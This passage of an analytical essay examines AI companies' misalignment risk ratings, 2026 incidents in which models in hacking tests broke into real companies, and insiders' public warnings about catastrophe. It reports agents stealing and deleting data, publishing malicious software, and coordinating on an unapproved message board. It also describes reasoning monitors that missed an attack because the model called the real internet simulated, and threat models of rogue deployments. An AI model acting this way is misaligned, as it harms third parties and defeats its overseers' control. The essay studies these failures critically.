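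That would still compare one opinion with another. For its own survey, METR suggests a bolder approach: asking people how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, then actually taking AI away from some of them. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it. A company that did this with randomly chosen teams could compare their work with everyone else's, though its staff would presumably strongly dislike it.

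Anthropic could also have used the Opus 4.6 survey to test its employees' judgement. The survey's main question had a three-month deadline, so by May 2026 the company could have checked whether better tools had enabled the model to replace an entry-level researcher, and whether the eleven sceptics or the other five had been closer to the truth. By then, however, its staff had Mythos and may not have tried very hard to get more out of the older model. The five could then argue, perhaps correctly, that the conditions for their forecast had never been met.

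## Developers' risk ratings and the incidents of 2026

Every few months, Anthropic uses staff opinion, test results and descriptions of its safeguards to give each kind of catastrophic risk from its models a verbal rating. Until August 2026, it rated the risk from misaligned models, which act in ways their developer did not intend, as "very low". That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real companies. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, but they contradicted some of the beliefs behind the rating.

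### How Anthropic reached "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four dangers. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, and the third is the automation of research. The fourth is sabotage, in which an AI model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, making a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research so that the company trusts a more dangerous successor. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

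Its argument was mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and rested on four claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains them, gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests before release found no such goals.
- The model was not capable of undermining those tests, for example by recognising them and hiding its behaviour.
- It could do little complicated reasoning without writing it down, and it was not good enough at long software projects.

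Anthropic then described the safeguards that might catch the model if these claims were wrong, and went through eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster. In one, a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there on its own.

In his review *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a more explicit version of the argument from August. Anthropic breaks each risk into the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure these quantities. As far as he knows, "very low", "low" and "medium" also have no strict definitions, so nobody can score them as they would a probability.

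Many of the claims also depend on one assumption, that models have little ability to act covertly. Suppose a disaster can happen only if three safeguards fail, and each misses one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. But if there is a 5% chance that the model can hide its intentions from every safeguard, the probability becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.051

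or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that the shared assumption is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail too.

Anthropic's misalignment rating changed little while its models became much more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview.

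| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The summary of the June document originally gave the rating as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the section containing the argument. Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low".

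### Before the summer

AI companies test a model's hacking skill by asking it to break into an invented target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They switch off the safeguards that would make a released model refuse, so the test is safe only if the model can't reach anyone's real systems.

Both companies believed that their test environments were closed off. The instructions in Anthropic's tests told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic had also spent the spring improving its security, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it admits that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. For these, the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and had generally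 reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI later admitted that one of its teams had noticed models communicating without authorisation in late May, according to a letter from US congressman Casar (2026) to Anthropic's chief executive. Nobody at OpenAI alerted senior staff to the significance of this warning.

### Three disclosures in two weeks

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises the results. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were apparently trying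 to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic made its own disclosure just over a week after OpenAI's.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported three break-ins. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's invented target, taking user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real.

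A configuration mistake had left all these tests connected to the internet. The earliest of the three break-ins happened in April, so Anthropic didn't notice it for about three months. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything either, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet while being tested. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports 19 such actions in ten runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake can't explain the actions.

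In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The company therefore did not know, when it rated Opus 4.6's sabotage risk in February, that that version had already broken into real systems.

### What the break-ins disproved

A developer who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely should still expect some smaller failures, so these incidents don't refute a "very low" rating. In Anthropic's four cases, each run involved a single copy of Claude that kept working on its assigned exercise. The company found no hidden goals or attempts to conceal what the models had done.

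The incidents disproved the beliefs that the test environments were closed and that the companies would quickly notice if they weren't. They also weakened the second of the February claims, about tests before release. Anthropic says its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

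Anthropic's main defence is that the models ran without their usual protection. It tested the blocking filters of a released model, Claude Fable 5, and found that they would have stopped the three main incidents. Casar objected to an earlier version of this claim because outsiders couldn't check it while Anthropic withheld the logs. The company has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, but not the others.

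Less reassuringly, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitors accepted this. This matters for the rating because Anthropic relies heavily on written reasoning to tell whether a model is dangerous.

Anthropic had at first made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. The company then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence. When the signs that the environment was real became clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the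 attack in most replays.

The July explanation fits what Tetlock calls a belief-system defence, in this case the claim that something from outside interfered. It was partly true, because Anthropic thinks a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic corrected itself much better than most of the experts Tetlock studied. Within two months it had tested the explanation, publicly withdrawn it, and concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards finishing the task and had acted recklessly.

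The Opus 4.7 case also shows a gap in what the rating covers. The model knew its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. Anthropic's February definition of sabotage included inadvertent harm, but Mowshowitz says the August version excludes honest mistakes. He thinks the events at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm, which suggests that a model could do great damage unintentionally.

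### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. It covers the period up to 15 July, but the company took later disclosures into account when it raised the misalignment rating to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating.

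This can be sound reasoning. Suppose that Anthropic is 90% sure it would notice serious misbehaviour, and puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 if it would and 1 in 1,000 if it wouldn't. Its overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.1% = 0.019%

It then learns that a break-in went unnoticed for three months, which it considers ten times as likely if its detection is poor as if it is good. By Bayes' rule, its confidence that its detection is good should fall from 90% to 47%, and its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe should triple to about 0.057%, which is still far below 1%. Anthropic could therefore raise the rating while still thinking its original argument is fairly good, because the rating has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

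The other reading is that Anthropic changed the label to protect its argument. In the example, the estimate rises because one claim has become less credible. Anthropic instead made a general allowance for uncertainty and kept its conclusion, so it could return to "very low" once the incidents seem less recent, without fixing anything. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be confident of noticing a dangerous model when it failed to notice 141,006 test runs with open internet access. Anthropic could answer that its monitoring covered its own staff's use of AI much better than it covered outside tests. But the company hadn't known that this gap mattered, and a dangerous model would do the most harm where monitoring was weak.

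Mowshowitz also finds Anthropic's ratings inconsistent. Anthropic rates the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned as "low". The total risk from misalignment can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if the labels mean the same thing throughout, the arguments never supported rating the total "very low". He would be inclined to say "medium", although he thinks the report reflects well on Anthropic overall because it disclosed so much.

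Anthropic's decision to raise the rating looks right, and more so since September, when it concluded that its models had behaved worse than it believed in July. Its view that the arguments still supported "very low" is much harder to defend. In the same report, Anthropic also changed a rating it had already published, which is a reason to distrust such arguments.

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But when it rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low in February 2026, it had not considered these platforms. It now says the risk at that time was low rather than very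 low, and that other similar problems are more likely than it had thought.

A reader of the February report could not have spotted the problem behind either correction by checking its reasoning, because Anthropic had left something out. Omissions are hard to find in a chain of claims, since each stated claim can look well supported even when a missing one would change the conclusion.

### The space shuttle

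NASA also had to estimate the chance of a disaster before one had happened, and in its case the outcome is known. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the investigating commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman pointed out that on the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

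The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, or about one in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the risk per mission had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident were much weaker evidence than the accident itself. They were only 1.27 times as probable on the managers' estimate of the risk as on the engineers', whereas the loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was a thousand times as probable on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'. Safe years with AI are weak evidence for the same reason.

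NASA had warnings before a booster rocket's seal failed on Challenger. The boosters' rubber seals had eroded on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. On one flight the damage went a third of the way through a seal, and officials took this to mean that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman later argued that any erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody understood the seals well enough.

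Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour behind its incidents in earlier system cards. Mythos Preview, for instance, had searched for user credentials through low-level access to running programs. The company sought to reassure by describing the summer's incidents as more severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of misalignment. This is not very reassuring, because NASA also knew about the problem that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. But Anthropic responded differently, by suspending tests and raising its risk rating.

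The shuttle case isn't evidence of how often managers misjudge risk, because people remember it for the managers' mistake. NASA's engineers also had records from earlier rockets and tests of engine parts, while nobody at an AI company has failure rates for the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. AI engineers' estimates therefore deserve less trust than the shuttle engineers' estimates did.

But Feynman could see the disagreement only because he asked managers and engineers separately, and both gave numbers. Anthropic published only a one-word rating. The Next Web reports that the decision to raise it "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, but readers can't tell who they were or how much they disagreed. Separate estimates from the people who build the safeguards and the people who decide on releases would be more useful than a single agreed label.

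### Decisions that cost money

The companies have delayed their own work over safety, which they would have little reason to do if the ratings were only public relations. Casar notes that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. Anthropic paused outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In the spring, its product teams had also paused work on most new features while the company improved its security.

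These decisions are good evidence that the companies take the danger seriously, but they don't show that the ratings are accurate. A company can sincerely believe its estimate and make sacrifices because of it even if the estimate is ten times too low.

Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, is weaker evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company will keep the model to itself but is not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be too dangerous to release, but that it might also be specialised for Anthropic's own work, or that the company might not want to help its competitors.

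### What outside reviewers can see

Months before the incidents came to light, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage argument for Opus 4.6 and questioned whether the company's tests were sensitive enough, since a model that recognises a test may behave better. The tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected they had missed more. In its review of the 2025 pilot, METR had raised a related worry that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. METR said this possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

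Both times, METR still agreed that the risk was low. For Opus 4.6, it said it was more confident because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the January break-in. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was true, but a reviewer who depends on a company's records will also miss anything the company has missed.

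For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them hard to shut down, and that this would become substantially easier in the coming months.

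That conclusion is compatible with METR's view that a catastrophe was very unlikely, because it concerns a much smaller event. It is also more useful for checking METR's judgement. The attack on Hugging Face in July, in which hundreds of agents worked together without permission, was at least the sort of thing METR had said was possible.

The companies had no right to block this publication, whereas Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its case on automated research. But any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its private information, and they could remove such information from the text. METR mentioned removals only if it thought they mattered a great deal for its conclusions. It also admits that it needs good relations with the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant.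 Readers therefore have more reason to trust what METR published than to assume that it found no problems beyond those it mentioned.

Nobody outside Anthropic reviewed the August report before it came out. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some power over how the company is run, can demand an outside review but did not. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal documents and messages, which took 24 minutes. According to its review, which Anthropic published, one section was more reassuring than the full record supports, and the company had completely removed an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. These criticisms are useful, but Mythos 5 was one of the models the report rated.

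Anthropic has since agreed to an independent METR investigation of the four break-ins. It will last at least eight weeks, and staff may share confidential information with the investigators. Casar had asked Anthropic in August to confirm whether there were only three incidents, and did not get a full answer. Anthropic found the fourth that month, in transcripts that its first search had missed and that it was collecting for METR.

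## AI company staff and prominent researchers who warn in public

A company's risk rating doesn't show whether its staff disagree, but some employees give their own views in public. They may report facts that outsiders can't see, such as whether the company has a plan for controlling its future models. They may also report what they and their colleagues believe, or forecast a catastrophe. Insiders know more than outsiders about their company's plans and their colleagues' beliefs, but they have had no more practice than anyone else at forecasting extinction.

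### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that once AI automates AI research, there is a "real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down now, but Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* describes the letter as a call for a slowdown.

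In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the letter was deliberately worded narrowly so that people could sign without agreeing about the size of the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed although he doesn't know whether slowing down will ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thinks humanity must slow down to survive. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how likely the signatory thinks a catastrophe is. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, complains that the letter is too soft. In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and a bridge would be closed at once if its engineers were that worried.

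The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
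| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

The Google DeepMind share is probably too high, because the 199 signatures seem to come from all of Google, including its cloud and hardware divisions, while the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. Researchers probably signed at a higher rate than staff overall, since Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. But recruiters and sales staff signed too, and many signatories gave no job title.

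Mowshowitz concludes that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. More than a thousand were worried enough to sign the letter's cautious request, and the comments show that some are much more worried than that. The letter doesn't show what the other 96% think. Some may disagree with it, and others may never have heard of it.

Most people also risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording. A limit on every company would also threaten a leading company less than slowing down alone would. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, perhaps because they saw some risk in signing.

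### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's number

Jacob Coxon signed the letter and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who choose their words carefully in public express the same fear in private.

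The famous estimate of more than 10% came from Evan Hubinger, who replied to Coxon's post and still works at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* attributes a 10% chance by the end of the decade to Coxon. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) makes the same mistake. Both combine Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, which makes the warning much more extreme. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall in the first four. Hubinger may think most of the danger comes early, but he didn't say so.

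Coxon's more specific claims received less attention. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate under competitive pressure, rather than fake. He said researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. His complaint was about what such pressure would lead to, so even his description of his workplace was partly a forecast.

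Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This statement is better evidence than his percentage because it concerns something he works on every day, and Anthropic could refute it by publishing a plan.

Coxon's post collected more than 115 million views, but its popularity isn't evidence that the warning is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Earlier warnings have also failed. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. This anecdote is second-hand, and nobody has a full list of such predictions from which to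 work out how often insiders are right.

### What speakers stand to gain

Most financial incentives at an AI company favour reassuring the public. Employees with equity lose money if a warning frightens investors or brings strict regulation. People are also reluctant to attack their friends' work, and legal agreements can stop them from speaking. The Hill reports that 13 current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, complained about broad confidentiality agreements in a 2024 open letter.

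Other incentives favour alarm. Safety researchers have jobs because people think AI is dangerous, and a dramatic warning can quickly make an unknown employee famous. Companies may also benefit if a warning makes their products seem powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a possible Anthropic share sale at a $2 trillion valuation. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that some warnings might be partly a marketing strategy.

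Marketing is a poor explanation for these two warnings in particular. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan for controlling its future product. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has a financial interest in OpenAI because he holds equity in it, but he accused that company as well.

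Some critics think people who really feared extinction would stop building AI. Down To Earth gives three reasons they might continue: they expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, they think they can only learn to make dangerous systems safe by building them, or they believe someone worse will build them first. These reasons make the fear believable, but people who enjoy their jobs also have a motive to accept them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate the third reason and could stop.

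A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight because it is harder to explain as self-serving. English and American courts have long made an exception to the hearsay rule for such statements, on the theory that people rarely invent things that harm them. Speaking against one's interest is evidence of honesty, but an honest person can still be wrong.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is heading for a catastrophe. If it is, half of the researchers in Coxon's position would come to fear one. If it isn't, 40% would fear one anyway, because they hear the same arguments from the same colleagues. If the observer then becomes completely sure that one such researcher is sincere, the likelihood ratio is

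0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25

and the observer's probability should rise from 10% to only about 12%. No sacrifice by the researcher could raise it further, since the observer is already sure of the researcher's sincerity. If only 5% of researchers would be afraid in the safe case, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and the probability would rise to 53%. The value of a sincere warning therefore depends on how closely researchers' fears follow the real danger, which nobody has measured.

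The number of people who could have given the warning also matters. If one in a thousand of the 26,000 employees in Trask's count were convinced that disaster was near, that would be 26 people, so one resignation would not be surprising even if almost everyone else were calm.

### Twelve interviews

Later in September, the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

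These numbers don't show what AI company staff in general believe. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade says this on the project's website. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12, so the other ten may change these numbers.

Palisade Research, which conducted the interviews, was not neutral either. It describes its mission as helping people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, used to work at Anthropic and is one of the twelve interviewees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he also spoke at an event in April where online content creators got advice on spreading the message that AI could wipe out humanity. This does not make the interviews dishonest, but an organisation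 with the opposite aim could probably have found twelve employees who were not worried.

The interviews are more useful for the speakers' reasons than for their percentages. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. This is good advice, but viewers can't know from it which way to correct, because her salary could tempt her either to play down the danger or to exaggerate how powerful her employer's technology is.

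Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* collects individual estimates and flags a conflict of interest for people who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI. It doesn't flag one for people whose careers depend on warning about AI, although they have a conflict of interest too.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Prominent researchers outside the companies have less to fear from an employer, but they still have reputations to protect. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. JLW Newsletter (2026), an unsigned and therefore weak source, reports that Hinton estimates the risk at 10–20%, Bengio at about 20% and LeCun at less than 0.01%. If those figures are right, Bengio's estimate is at least 2,000 times LeCun's.

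Hinton changed his mind about AI in 2023 and left Google. Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton gave his age as one reason for leaving and warned that the technology was becoming more dangerous. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but the new language models persuaded him that it could arrive much sooner. He also came to think that digital minds have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn different things and share them almost instantly. He knows of few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent.

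Bengio changed his view in the same year, after ChatGPT led him to expect human-level AI within about five to twenty years instead of many decades. He concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system reliably follow human intentions. Even if somebody solved that problem, he thought, a few people could use the system to do enormous damage. He has written that he found the arguments about these risks hard to accept earlier because they threatened his sense that his life's work was good.

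LeCun still argues that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well, so making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He thinks the desire to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, so an AI wouldn't have it unless someone built it in. He also expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by giving it fixed objectives and limits.

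Hinton and Bengio had spent decades on neural networks and had an interest in being proud of that work. Their willingness to warn that the results might be disastrous is therefore good evidence that they are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. Hinton's old and new expectations about timing can't both be correct, so even a founder of the field can misjudge its pace by decades. Most of what changed in 2023 was evidence about how fast AI was improving, and a researcher could accept all of it and still agree with LeCun that capable systems will be controllable.

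Tetlock's foxes changed their minds more readily than his hedgehogs and made better forecasts, which slightly favours people who update. But someone can update too much, and someone who expected the new evidence has no reason to change their mind. A fairer test of LeCun would be whether he said in advance what language models would fail to do, and whether he became less confident each time they did something he had ruled out. If he reinterprets every success as something other than real intelligence, he is using a belief-system defence. The same test applies to Hinton and Bengio if AI progress stalls.

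All three now have a stake in their views. Bengio leads a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI, LeCun left Meta to start a company based on an alternative to language models, and Hinton is famous for his warnings. They may have acquired these stakes because of their opinions, but the stakes make it harder for each to change his mind again.

Paul Christiano changed his view more recently. Chivers describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so his September warning that "most people could die" departed from his earlier views. He gave the warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. His new job and new view reinforce each other, as one would expect whether or not he is right.

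### Mathematicians looking in from outside

On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society asked it to treat the pace of AI development as an emergency. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presents the letter as an answer to people who dismiss the danger as company hype, arguing that mathematicians can see the progress for themselves. Terence Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had collaborated with the industry.

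The rule about collaborators makes the letter more independent than a statement by employees. Its signatories are well qualified to say that AI now works at the level of top mathematicians in many areas. They infer that AI is probably about as strong in cybersecurity and in developing biological and chemical agents, but they are not experts in those fields. The laboratory trial with beginners in biology is a reason to be careful with that inference. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, similarly thinks most of the insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect disaster to come, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. He does find Coxon's account of the companies plausible.

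Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, tried to work out what to believe without claiming to be an expert. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the scientific panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had given up mathematical research immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. This was a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because Tsimerman also said that he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

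Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject. He would feel obliged to act if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, and he wondered how he could look at his young grandson if he did nothing. Even outsiders with no shares in AI companies can have a motive for believing that the risk is low.

He justifies the institute's work by calculating that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The 0.1 is as much a guess as any estimate of the risk itself, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such probabilities applies equally to it.

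Gowers's more useful idea is to sort arguments into layers. The first layer contains whatever occurs to someone who has just started thinking about AI risk, the second the standard replies, the third the answers to those replies, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to want things before it could want to kill people. He now thinks he was offering little more than first-layer arguments. He has since read the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and found it better than he expected, but he remains too uncertain to recommend any particular view.

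The layers of objection and reply show an outsider where to look next, but not who is right, because enthusiasts for a false theory can also answer every objection. LeCun says that AI won't want to dominate anyone. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on. LeCun can answer that engineers will build in limits, which raises the question of whether anyone knows how to do that for a system much more capable than its makers. On that question, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet is more useful to an outsider than his 10% estimate. LeCun could still reply that a different kind of AI would be easier to control, but he would then have to show how.
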